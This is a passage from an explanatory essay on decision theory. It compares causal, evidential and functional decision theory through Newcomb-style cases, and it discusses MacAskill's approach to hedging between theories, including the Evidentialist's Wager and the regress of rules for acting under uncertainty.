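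His argument is stronger when the process gradually turns into a simulation of the agent. As with the choice between two similarly priced hotels, the change of verdict is harmless if r rises smoothly, but not if r jumps from 0 to 0.98. Demski replies that CDT's verdict can change just as suddenly when a small difference alters what causes what. In his example, a coin determines which of two causal structures an agent will face, and slightly adjusting the coin's bias could change CDT's advice. But this adjustment changes the value of each option only slightly, so the example resembles the harmless case in which r rises smoothly.

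### Finding out what depends on what

MacAskill concludes that FDT is "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". Demski answers that the same is true of CDT, which takes a description of the causal structure as given and doesn't explain how an agent could learn it. He concedes that it may be easier to explain how we learn about physical causes.

MacDermott and colleagues compare the theories by the data each one needs. EDT needs only records of what similar agents see, do and receive when they face the same problem. The data for CDT can come from a randomised trial that assigns acts to people in a way the predictor couldn't have foreseen. For FDT, nobody can yet say, even in principle, what observations or experiments would reveal the facts it needs. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that Pearl has given a convincing account of how to discover causes, and that nobody has done the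 same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

Demski doubts that physical causes are always easier to find. He imagines a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself. The robot might find it easier to learn that it controls the simulation than to learn that the two run on separate computers and don't influence each other.

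What the robot learns about its copy depends on how its own moves are varied. If it varies them by reasoning differently, the copy's moves will vary in the same way. If someone else sets them by tossing a coin, the copy's moves won't change. A causal decision theorist will trust the coin-toss experiment, while an FDT agent has some reason to trust the other one, since she wants to know what varies with her reasoning. So evidence has some bearing on FDT. But it is hard to think of a similar experiment for a predictor who has merely read the agent's diary, and CDT has a much better developed account of what the arrows in its causal graphs mean.

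### Logical dependence and updatelessness

FDT departs from CDT in two ways, and its simplicity and generality don't support both equally. MacDermott and colleagues separate the two departures using mechanised causal graphs, which have an extra node for the agent's decision rule. The rule specifies what she would do for each possible observation. An accurate prediction depends on this rule.

An *updateful* theory evaluates acts and takes the agent's observations as given, while an *updateless* theory evaluates whole decision rules without taking any observation as given. Either kind can be evidential, causal or functional, and it is functional if its graph includes logical dependence. This gives six theories, including EDT and CDT. FDT is the functional, updateless one.

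| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT recommends taking one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem without appealing to logical dependence. The agent's decision rule was already in place when the predictor examined her, so it physically influenced the prediction. Adding logical dependence changes the theory's verdict only in the twin case, because the twin's rule has no physical connection to the agent's.

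Updatelessness provides most of the simplicity that Yudkowsky and Soares claim for FDT. An agent who always follows the rule she would have wanted to bind herself to doesn't need to make commitments or wear blindfolds. The physical version of updatelessness needs no counterlogicals, and one could test it by randomly assigning decision rules to people before the predictor examines them. But updatelessness also leads to FDT's worst verdicts. All three updateless theories recommend taking the box with the bomb, because they evaluate the choice as part of a rule instead of taking the sight of the bomb as given.

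Logical dependence supports FDT's claim to generality because it lets one rule cover twins, predictors and other players, but it also requires everything the theory hasn't yet supplied. Someone who values this generality but can't accept FDT's verdict in the Bomb case could adopt updateful FDT, under which an agent cooperates with a twin and pays $100 to avoid burning to death. MacDermott and colleagues know of no earlier discussion of updateful FDT, though they see some similarity to Spohn's theory.

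Updateless EDT is a more serious competitor on simplicity. It agrees with FDT in all three problems, and an agent can apply it using only observed correlations. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only about cases that philosophers consider doubtful, such as the Smoking Lesion. It also avoids the problem raised by MacAskill's series of cases, because it doesn't distinguish a simulation from a gene that predicts the agent's rule equally well. However, it still manages the news whenever having a certain rule is evidence of something that the rule doesn't affect. Anyone who thinks this is a mistake will need either CDT's graph or FDT's in addition to correlations.

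### Revising causal decision theory

Other philosophers have tried to handle the counterexamples to CDT by changing how it evaluates acts, while still treating predictions already made as outside the agent's control. The best-known change requires acts to be ratifiable, but it leaves Mary with no acceptable option in Murder Lesion and gives bad advice in Gupta's example about cigars and cigarettes.

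Ralph Wedgwood compares each act with a benchmark, which in each state is the average utility of the available acts. He weights the act's differences from the benchmark by the probability of each state conditional on the act, as EDT does. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is $500 above the benchmark whether or not box B is full, so he recommends it. With Joyce's figures for Murder Lesion, shooting is 15 below the benchmark if Mary has the lesion and 5 above it if she doesn't. Two-thirds of people who shoot have the lesion, so shooting scores about −8.3. Refraining scores about −3.9, so on his view she should refrain.

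This is one rule that needs no counterlogicals, and it gives the verdicts that most critics of CDT with causal sympathies want in both cases. But it fails in Three Shells, in which an almost perfect predictor has guessed which of three shells the agent will choose:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose B | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Choose C | 0 | 10 | 9 |

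An agent who chooses A can expect 5, while one who chooses B or C can expect 9. But A beats its benchmark by about 3.3, and B and C beat theirs by only about 2.7, so Wedgwood's rule recommends A. A is also the only ratifiable option. If we remove C, B beats its benchmark by 4.5 and A by 2.5, so the rule recommends B. It is strange that an agent should choose A over B only because C is available, when she doesn't choose C.

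Gallow's revision distinguishes two kinds of good news that an act can bring: that the world is good in ways the agent doesn't control, and that the act itself would do a lot of good. Gallow thinks the agent should ignore the first kind and choose acts that bring the second. Taking only one box is a sign that it contains a million dollars, but not that leaving the $1,000 behind does any good, so she should take both. Pressing the psychopath button is a sign that pressing it will kill her, so she should refrain. This explains well why the two cases seem different, and it isn't an arbitrary exception. But Jack Spencer argues that Gallow's theory has counterexamples too.

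Spencer gives up the idea that rational agents always maximise the same quantity. His proposal works roughly as follows:

1. Hold fixed everything outside the agent's control, as CDT does. An option is permissible if it comes out best and would still come out best once she had decided on it.
2. If no option passes this test, hold less of history fixed, giving up the latest events first, and try again.
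3. If necessary, continue until even the laws of nature are no longer fixed, and stop as soon as some option passes.

Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem and paying $100 to avoid the bomb both pass immediately. In Random Coin, no option passes while Death's prediction is fixed. Once it is no longer fixed, staying and fleeing are both worth nothing and the coin is worth $499, so the traveller buys the coin. The buyer of Oesterheld and Conitzer's boxes keeps his money for a similar reason. These verdicts match our intuitions better than those of CDT, EDT or FDT.

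It does so with a more complicated rule, and some of the complications look arbitrary. Bernhard Salow pointed out to Spencer that the theory's advice can depend on which of two predictors predicts first. The advice also seems to change in Death on Olympus when a useless option is removed. If the road to Aleppo is closed, staying in Damascus is better than climbing, wherever Death is, so staying passes the theory's test and the traveller stays. If the road is open, neither city passes, and she climbs. So opening a road that would lead only to her death changes her choice between the other two options. FDT tells her to climb either way, and its simplicity is an advantage here because it avoids a distinction that is hard to justify.

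### Briggs's result

These theories may fail for a common reason. R. A. Briggs compares choosing an act to holding an election in which the voters are the agent's possible future selves, one for each act she might choose. Each self ranks the acts using the beliefs she would have after choosing. In Newcomb's problem, the self who took one box and the self who took two both rank two-boxing higher. In Psychopath Button, each self prefers the act she didn't choose.

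Briggs thinks an adequate decision theory should satisfy two demands. A Pareto principle requires the agent to prefer one act to another if all her future selves do. A principle of self-sovereignty gives each self a special say about the act she would have chosen. Briggs proves that no decision theory can satisfy both in every case, much as voting theorems show that no electoral system can have every feature we want.

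If Briggs is right about the two demands, every decision theory has counterexamples. FDT, for instance, violates the Pareto principle by recommending one box in Newcomb's problem. Spencer accepts the proof but rejects both principles. He thinks Three Shells refutes self-sovereignty, and he uses a case like Death on Olympus against the Pareto principle. In his case, an agent points to one of two boxes, one of which contains $100, and receives an extra $5 if she points with her right hand. A predictor tries to put the money in the box she won't point to, and succeeds 90% of the time with people who use their right hand but only half the time with people who use their left. She would get $5 more by using her right hand, whichever box she points to and wherever the money is. But people who use their right hand average $15, while people who use their left average $50.

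Someone who agrees with Spencer that she should use her left hand can still hope for a theory without counterexamples, but someone who finds both of Briggs's principles compelling has to accept some and decide which are least bad. If two theories' worst verdicts seem equally bad to her, she could reasonably use simplicity to break the tie. Simplicity wouldn't help much in choosing between FDT and Spencer's theory, because FDT has the shorter formula but leaves more of what an agent needs to know unexplained.

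## Deciding while uncertain which theory is correct

Someone who has weighed the counterexamples and the theoretical virtues may still be unsure whether CDT, EDT, FDT or some other theory is correct. Philosophers call this *decision-theoretic uncertainty*. She has to decide how confident to be in each theory, and then what to do given that confidence. For example, if she is 60% confident in CDT and 40% confident in EDT, she still needs a way to decide how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem.

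### How confident to be in each theory

An example with invented numbers shows how counterexamples bear on the first question. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.5 in CDT, 0.3 in EDT and 0.2 in FDT. These figures reflect everything she thinks about the theories, including how simple and general she finds them, except for their verdicts in three cases. She then considers Random Coin, where CDT forbids buying a coin that may save her life; XOR Blackmail, where EDT recommends paying in response to a letter although the payment does no good; and Bomb, where FDT recommends taking the box with a bomb in it.

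Each intuition contradicts one theory and agrees with the other two. She thinks she would be four times as likely to find an intuition compelling if a theory it agrees with were correct as if the theory it contradicts were correct. To update on Random Coin, she multiplies her credences in EDT and FDT by four, which gives 0.5, 1.2 and 0.8, and divides each by their total, 2.5. Doing the same for the other cases gives:

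| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| After Random Coin | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| After XOR Blackmail | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 0.5 |
| After Bomb | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Her final credences are the same as her initial ones, after each theory has in turn had the highest credence. If she had read only about the first two cases, she would have favoured FDT. Once all three counterexamples cancel out, simplicity and generality decide which theory she favours, and they favour FDT only if they already gave it the highest credence at the start. DiGiovanni, who thinks intuitive verdicts shouldn't count for or against a theory, would never change the credences and would reach the same result.

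This result assumes that the three intuitions are equally strong. If the bomb intuition counts ten to one, the coin intuition four to one, and the termite letter intuition two to one, she ends with credences of about 0.42 in CDT, 0.51 in EDT and 0.07 in FDT. The calculation also assumes that the intuitions are independent, given which theory is correct. That would be wrong if, for example, a general horror of avoidable death produced both the bomb and termite letter intuitions. Finally, it assumes that each theory gives the verdict attributed to it, although Random Coin counts only against some versions of CDT.

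The most doubtful assumption is that one of the three theories is correct. Suppose she had started with a credence of 0.1 in some other theory consistent with all three intuitions, and reduced her other credences in proportion. Her credence in that theory would rise to about 0.31. Spencer's revision of CDT is one candidate, since it recommends buying the coin, refusing to pay for the letter and avoiding the bomb. So evenly matched counterexamples don't favor any of the three theories over the others, but they make it more likely that all three are false.

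### Three rules for acting on divided confidence

The simplest answer to the second question is to follow the theory one is most confident in, a rule called My Favourite Theory. Under this rule, the agent in the example does whatever CDT recommends. But what the rule recommends depends on how finely she divides the theories. If she splits her 0.5 credence in CDT evenly between Joyce's and Arntzenius's versions, EDT becomes her favourite theory at 0.3, although her total confidence in CDT has not changed.

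My Favourite Theory also ignores how much is at stake. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which box A is empty, and box B contains $1,000,000 if a 99% reliable predictor expected the agent to take only B. According to EDT, taking only B is better by $980,000, and according to CDT it makes no difference. Someone who is 90% confident in CDT therefore loses nothing on either theory by taking only B, but My Favourite Theory also lets her take both boxes. A defender could add that she should break ties using her second-favourite theory. But if someone puts a penny in box A, CDT favours taking both boxes, so My Favourite Theory tells her to take both.

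Nozick proposed a different rule after noticing that people's answers to Newcomb's problem change with the payoffs. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, his doctoral thesis, gives more extreme versions of Nozick's examples, both with an infallible predictor:

- The transparent box contains a stick of gum. The opaque box contains a wish that will save a million children if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. It seems clear that she should leave the gum.
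- The transparent box contains a wish that will save a million children. The opaque box contains another such wish and a stick of gum if the predictor expected her to take only that box. It seems clear that she should take both boxes.

EDT recommends one box in both cases and CDT recommends two boxes in both, so neither theory matches both intuitions. Nozick concluded that neither is adequate alone. He proposed giving each theory a weight and evaluating an act by the weighted sum of the two theories' valuations. His weights represent the legitimate force of each principle, not anyone's uncertainty, so his proposal is a new decision theory.

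MacAskill keeps the sum but uses the agent's credences as the weights. A theory's *choiceworthiness* for an act is how strongly it favours the act, all things considered, which for CDT, EDT and FDT is the expected utility they assign to it. Under MacAskill's rule, an agent should maximise expected choiceworthiness:

- value of a = Σ (credence in theory T) × (value of a according to T)

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better by $1,000 according to CDT, and one-boxing is better by $979,000 according to both EDT and FDT. Weighted by the credences in the toy example, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × $979,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $489,000. My Favourite Theory instead recommends two-boxing.

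MacAskill argues that his rule explains more than Nozick's. Nozick doesn't explain why the weights should have any particular values, or why one should add the two kinds of value. Treating the weights as credences explains both, because an expected value is a sum weighted by credences. MacAskill also imagines an agent who faces both of the choices about wishes at once. She should apparently leave the gum and take the transparent wish, although she knows that neither CDT nor EDT recommends that combination. This makes sense if she is hedging between two theories, at most one of which is right.

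### Explaining intuitions by the stakes

Most people think that one should smoke in the Smoking Lesion, as CDT recommends, and that Paul shouldn't press the psychopath button, as EDT recommends. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, argues that hedging makes sense of both intuitions. MacAskill's thesis measures the stakes in each case by dividing what one would lose by disobeying EDT, if EDT is correct, by what one would lose by disobeying CDT, if CDT is correct:

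- In Newcomb's problem, the ratio is about 99 to 1 for him, because he values a certain $1,000 about as much as a 1% chance of $1,000,000.
- In the Smoking Lesion, he imagines that the smoker would accept up to about a 10% chance of moving into the high-risk group for cancer in order to smoke. This gives a ratio of about 10 to 1.
- In Psychopath Button, he asks whether Paul would kill all psychopaths if doing so required firing a gun with one loaded chamber in a hundred at his own head. MacAskill thinks he wouldn't, so the ratio is above 99 to 1.

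Under MacAskill's rule, if the stakes are 99 times as high under EDT as under CDT, one should follow EDT when one's credence in it is above 1%. If they are 10 times as high, one should follow EDT when one's credence in it is above about 9%. Someone whose credence in EDT is between these figures will smoke, take one box and not press the button.

On Levinstein and Soares's reading of Psychopath Button, FDT gives the same three verdicts, so these intuitions don't favour hedging over FDT. But a hedger's choice changes with the stakes, whereas FDT recommends smoking however bad the disease is. MacAskill imagines a lesion that makes people smoke before they are 35 and burst into flames on their 35th birthday. Susan turns 35 tomorrow and has a slight, whimsical desire for a cigarette. MacAskill finds it very clear that she shouldn't smoke, although smoking still causes no harm. He also thinks Paul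 should press the button if Paul has only hours to live and pressing it would kill the infant Hitler. MacAskill and colleagues also report a study in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT.

A causal decision theorist has another explanation for this pattern, which is that people may suspect the act has some causal influence. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, defend one-boxing on these grounds. If they couldn't rule out that their choice influenced the prediction, and knew that one-boxers averaged $900,000 and two-boxers about $100,000, they would take one box. But they would take both if the opaque box became transparent.

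This explanation fits the cases with changing stakes exactly as well as MacAskill's does. Someone who is certain of CDT but has a 5% suspicion that the act influences the outcome as strongly as the correlation suggests gives 5% of the weight to the values EDT uses and 95% to CDT's usual values, just like someone who is 5% confident in EDT. In comments on MacAskill's 2013 post *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the case in which taking both wishes seems right. He says that people can't really imagine being certain that the predictor is perfect, and that with a slightly fallible predictor even a one-boxer's theory recommends taking both.

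MacAskill replies that his intuitions stay the same if ten thousand children's lives replace the stick of gum, and concludes that tiny doubts can't explain them. But the doubts needn't be very large even with these stakes. In the first case, CDT would recommend one box to anyone who thought there was more than a 1% chance that her choice affected the contents. In the second, EDT would recommend two boxes if the predictor made mistakes more than about 0.5% of the time. Greene and colleagues' experiments also suggest that people may treat strong correlations as causal. It is hard to find evidence for MacAskill's explanation that isn't also evidence of these doubts.

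### Whether hedging favours causal theories

If MacAskill is right about the intuitions, they support EDT less than they seem to. Someone could one-box and refuse to press the button while being 98% confident in CDT. He suggests a fairer test with equal stakes. The transparent box contains $10, and the opaque box contains $20 if an infallible predictor expected the agent to take only that box. MacAskill, who says he used to be a "stark-raving one-boxer", has almost no intuition that one should take only the opaque box here. He starts to have it only when the opaque box might contain twenty times as much as the transparent one, which suggests a credence in EDT of about 5%.

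This argument overlooks cases, such as Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller, where the stakes favour CDT but intuition still goes against it. According to CDT, the buyer gains at least $0.50 by choosing the right box, and according to EDT, he loses $0.25 by buying either. A hedger should therefore decline only if he is more than two-thirds confident that CDT is wrong. Most people would presumably decline without hesitation, and a 5% credence in EDT can't explain why. MacAskill sets aside Egan's oracle and time traveller, and a gamble of Ahmed's that involves laws of nature, because he thinks they violate the letter of CDT but not its spirit. The seller case would be harder to set aside in this way, since it involves only an ordinary prediction.

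MacAskill's second argument concerns "why ain'cha rich?". An agent can apply his rule in a causal way, using her present credences in the theories, or in an evidential way, using the credences she would have after learning what she chose. These nearly always agree, but he constructs a case where they don't. Sophie is 51% confident in EDT and 49% confident in CDT, and takes what typical people do in Newcomb problems to be strong evidence about which theory is correct. She considers herself typical. If she takes one box, her credence in EDT will be 52%, and if she takes two, it will be 40%. The boxes contain wishes that save lives:

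| | Value if EDT is correct | Value if CDT is correct |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 2 million lives | 2 million lives |
| Two boxes | 1 million lives | 3 million lives |

One-boxing is worth 2 million lives whether the rule is applied causally or evidentially. If it is applied causally, two-boxing is worth 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98 million, so Sophie should take one box. If it is applied evidentially, two-boxing is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 million, so she should take both boxes, even though she can foresee that this will save fewer people. MacAskill concludes that one should hedge causally. He thinks it would be odd if the correct theory of hedging were causal and the correct decision theory evidential, so the case also weakens "why ain'cha rich?" as an argument for EDT.

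This seems to modestly favour CDT over EDT, but it doesn't count against FDT. Which theory is correct doesn't depend on Sophie's decision procedure, so an FDT agent would also hedge using her present credences in the theories.

### Hedging among all three theories

Hedging does not always help FDT, even though FDT often agrees with whichever of the other theories gives the more attractive verdict. MacAskill's rule follows the theory with the most at stake, and that is sometimes EDT alone. In the Smoking Lesion, refraining is better by $979,000 according to EDT, and smoking is better by $1,000 according to CDT and FDT. If c is the agent's credence in EDT, under this rule she should refrain when c × $979,000 is more than (1 − c) × $1,000, that is, when c is above 1/980. Someone who is 99% confident in FDT and 1% confident in EDT should therefore refrain, even though she is almost certain that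 refraining is a mistake.

The table applies the rule to five dilemmas, using the credences from the toy example and the payoffs from earlier sections. It assumes that burning to death is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Each figure is the advantage of the act in the first column.

| | CDT | EDT | FDT | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem: take one box | −$1,000 | $979,000 | $979,000 | $489,000 |
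| Smoking Lesion: refrain | −$1,000 | $979,000 | −$1,000 | $293,000 |
| XOR Blackmail: pay | −$1,000 | $999,000 | −$990 | $299,002 |
| Parfit's Hitchhiker: pay in the city | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $979,010 | $195,002 |
| Bomb: take Left | −$999,900 | −$999,900 | $100 | −$799,900 |

The hedger takes one box, refrains from smoking, pays for the termite letter, pays the driver and avoids the bomb. None of the three theories recommends this combination. In the Smoking Lesion and XOR Blackmail, she makes the same choices as EDT, which critics count against it. By the same rule, she would buy a box from Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller, because her credences are evenly split between CDT and its rivals and CDT assigns the choice higher stakes. Hedging therefore leaves her open to counterexamples, because she makes each theory's mistakes in the cases where that theory assigns the highest stakes.

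The second row is also a problem for MacAskill's explanation of the intuitions. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, the stakes in the Smoking Lesion are the same as in Newcomb's problem, so someone who one-boxes to hedge should also refrain from smoking. MacAskill's explanation works only if readers imagine much lower stakes in the Smoking Lesion. Experimenters could test it by asking people about both problems with identical payoffs.

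### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill and colleagues use hedging to argue that altruists should usually act as EDT recommends, even if they are far more confident in CDT. Their main example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes contain doses of a cure for a fatal disease. Box A contains one dose, and box B contains ten if a 99% reliable predictor expected the agent to take only B. Under CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life. Under EDT, taking one box is better by 9.9 − 1.1 = 8.8 lives. The argument runs roughly as follows:

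1. Informed people disagree about decision theory, so one should have at least some credence in EDT.
2. The universe is probably very large, and many agents elsewhere in time and space reason as one does and face similar problems. One's own choice is evidence of theirs. If one cares about the people they could save, this raises the stakes for EDT. It doesn't affect the stakes for CDT, because one can't influence these agents.
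3. When theories disagree, one should choose the act that does best on the theory with much more at stake, unless one's credence in that theory is very low by comparison.
4. So an altruist who has some credence in EDT should usually follow it.

Someone who is 1% confident in EDT will take one box only if EDT's stakes are 99 times as high as CDT's. Without other agents, they are 8.8 times as high, so other agents must raise them by a factor of 11.25. If her one-boxing makes each of the others 1% more likely to one-box, each adds 0.088 lives to EDT's stakes, and 1,025 of them are enough. The paper cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives.

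The second premise requires more than a large population. If agents who tend to do the opposite outnumbered those who choose alike, EDT would recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the stakes would still be higher under EDT. They think it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two groups balanced exactly, so that CDT determined the decision.

If the universe is infinite, infinitely many people receive the cure whichever option the agent and her counterparts choose, so it isn't obvious that one outcome is better. The paper compares larger and larger regions around the agent and prefers an act if its expected value is higher in every region beyond a certain size. The argument then succeeds with any credence in EDT above zero. But this approach can rank one world above another just because its beneficiaries are closer to the agent, even when both worlds contain the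 same people and each person is equally well off in both. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that avoiding it leaves many infinite worlds incomparable.

### Where FDT enters the wager

MacAskill and colleagues say that the argument also applies to someone choosing between CDT and FDT, because FDT takes account of some agents she can't influence. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) studies how such agents might benefit one another's values. Like theirs, it focuses on EDT but suggests that its analysis extends to other theories that recognise dependence between similar agents. Neither paper works through the case of someone with credence in all three theories, so the calculations below extend the original wager.

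In the boxes of medicine case, EDT and FDT both recommend taking one box, so the agent can add her credences in them. The stakes may be lower under FDT, because it counts only agents whose choices depend on the same decision procedure as hers, while EDT counts everyone whose choice correlates with hers.

EDT and FDT disagree about the Transparent Newcomb problem because an EDT agent takes the full box in front of her as given. But the two theories agree if she also cares about one other person who faces the same problem and is sure to choose as she does. If she leaves the $1,000, that is evidence that the other person would leave it too, and so that the predictor has probably filled the other person's box. This evidence is worth about $979,000 to her, much more than the $1,000 she gives up, so EDT recommends leaving the money, as FDT does.

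The same thing happens in XOR Blackmail with more people. For an owner who has received the letter, paying is good news about her own house, worth $999,000. But it is also evidence that similar owners elsewhere would pay, which costs each of them $990 on average. If she cares about 1,010 such owners as much as herself, EDT recommends refusing. In Bomb, an agent who sees the bomb does $999,900 worse by taking Left, but taking it is evidence that similar agents are disposed to take it and so save $100 each. If she cares about 10,000 of them as much as herself, EDT recommends taking Left.

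In the Smoking Lesion, the stakes remain at least 979 times as high under EDT as under FDT no matter how many people are added, as long as every agent who counts under FDT also counts under EDT. Under EDT, another person's refraining is further good news about her arteries, while under FDT it only deprives her of the pleasure of smoking.

In a large universe, the wager gives altruists a reason to follow FDT where it differs from EDT by ignoring observations, and a reason not to where it differs by ignoring correlations. This support for FDT is mixed, since it extends to the verdict that FDT's critics find most objectionable. The wager also gives no such reasons to people who care only about themselves.

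### Comparing stakes across theories

Hedging between theories requires putting their values on a common scale. *What to do when you don't know what to do* (Sepielli 2009) discusses the difficulty of comparing differences in value across rival moral views. If someone is torn between a theory that requires killing one person to save five and a theory that forbids it, she can't work out from either theory how its stakes compare with the other's.

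MacAskill and colleagues argue that the problem is much easier for decision theories. CDT and EDT both take the agent's utilities as given and multiply them by different probabilities, so one can compare their sums directly. They answer the objection that this scale guarantees EDT higher stakes with a counterexample. A charity donor has an evil twin, who faces a similar pair of boxes with half as much money in each and gives his winnings to an organisation that undoes the charity's work. The twins always choose alike. The twin's presence leaves CDT's advantage for two boxes at $10,000 but reduces EDT's advantage for one box from $9,600 to $4,800.

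That is a good defence of the common scale for CDT and EDT. It is less convincing for FDT, because FDT evaluates responses to an observation from a standpoint that doesn't take the observation as given. In Bomb, FDT's $100 is an average over situations that mostly contain no bomb, while the losses of $999,900 assume that the agent has seen one. If she could settle her response before looking, CDT would multiply that loss by her credence that she will find a bomb, and EDT would agree with FDT that being disposed to take Left is worth about $100. With the credences in the toy example, she should then plan to take Left if she thinks the chance of finding a bomb is below one in ten thousand, but after finding one, she should take Right. MacAskill's rule doesn't specify which standpoint to use when the theories disagree about it.

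### Domination by high-stakes theories

Even with a common scale, a theory that almost nobody believes can determine what a hedger does. If 10¹⁶ people faced the choice about the cure and each had a 1% correlation with the agent, a credence in EDT of one in a hundred trillion would be enough to make her take one box. The evidence from XOR Blackmail could then reduce her credence in EDT from 0.48 to 0.1875, as in the toy example, or to one in a billion, and she would still take one box, as EDT recommends.

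In the discussion of *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, Yudkowsky asks whether a hedger would be vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward and the agent pays him because even a tiny chance of it seems worth the money. If any theory she has some credence in recommends paying, the stakes according to that theory could outweigh everything else. MacAskill replies that someone who solves this problem by limiting how much any outcome can matter should apply a similar limit when hedging between theories. That would work, but the hedger's decision in the wager would then depend on where she set the limit.

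Domination is a serious problem for the wager because the wager's conclusion is supposed to hold across a wide variety of decisions. It matters less for MacAskill's original examples, where a credence of a few per cent in EDT is reasonable and the stakes are about a hundred to one. One could accept hedging in those cases and distrust it when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes enormous, though it is hard to say exactly where hedging stops being reasonable.

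### Uncertainty about the rule itself

An agent who is unsure which decision theory is correct is probably also unsure how to decide given that uncertainty. Suppose she has the credences in the toy example, faces Newcomb's problem, and is 90% confident in My Favourite Theory and 10% confident in maximising expected choiceworthiness. My Favourite Theory favours two boxes by $1,000, and the other rule favours one box by $489,000. She takes one box if she weighs the two rules by their stakes, but two if she follows the rule she is more confident in. To choose between these approaches she needs a third-level rule, and she may be unsure of that as well.

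*What to do when you don't know what to do when you...* (Sepielli, 2014) discusses a related problem. Solomon thinks retribution is probably a good reason to jail a murderer called Norman. A writer on moral uncertainty advises him to free Norman, because the stakes are higher if retribution is wrong. Solomon jails Norman anyway. The writer could say that freeing Norman would have been more rational, given Solomon's doubts about retribution. But one could also defend jailing Norman if Solomon had thought about how to act under uncertainty and reached a different view. The first answer ignores some of Solomon's uncertainty, and the second lets his mistakes about rationality determine what is rational for him.

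MacAskill gives two replies to the regress. First, if it is arbitrary to account for uncertainty about theories but not about rules for hedging, it is equally arbitrary for ordinary decision theory to account only for uncertainty about the world. The only non-arbitrary option would be to ignore all uncertainty, which would mean giving up decision theory. This reply shows that ordinary decision theory faces the same problem, but it doesn't solve the regress.

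His second reply is that the agent can stop when all the rules she takes seriously agree. The causal and evidential ways of hedging agree about almost everything, for instance, so someone who is uncertain only between them will rarely need to go further. He admits that agreement may never come, and constructs an example. At every level, Sophie has a credence of 18/23 in a risk-neutral rule, which maximises expected value, and 5/23 in a risk-averse one, which maximises the expected square root of value:

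1. At the first level, the risk-neutral rule favours option A by 1, and the risk-averse rule favours B by 4.
2. Weighing these by her credences, A is worth 18/23 and B is worth 20/23, so a risk-neutral agent chooses B. Taking square roots first gives 18/23 for A and 10/23 for B, so a risk-averse agent chooses A.
3. The two rules have now swapped recommendations, and the risk-averse one again has four times as much at stake. The same calculation at the next level swaps them back, and so on for ever.

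MacAskill thinks there is no fact about which option is most rational for Sophie. Trammell (2021) shows that the levels converge under certain conditions, one of which is that one can measure how much better one option is than another. That would help agents who meet the conditions, but someone who doubts the conditions has another source of uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge to the wager. They don't think anyone should give zero credence to My Favourite Theory, so they assume that a solution exists and argue only that, if one ought to hedge, one should follow EDT.

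Nozick's rule doesn't start this regress. As a commenter on MacAskill's post points out, Nozick's weights don't represent uncertainty, so someone who accepts the rule is no longer uncertain between CDT and EDT. But she could still wonder whether the rule is right, and would then face the same problem.

*Metanormative regress* (2024) argues for stopping the regress with a norm that binds every agent, whatever she believes about it. Someone could then hedge without first being certain that she ought to. But if a norm can bind people who doubt it, a defender of CDT, EDT or FDT can claim that her own theory is such a norm, so people should follow it even when they are unsure that it is correct.
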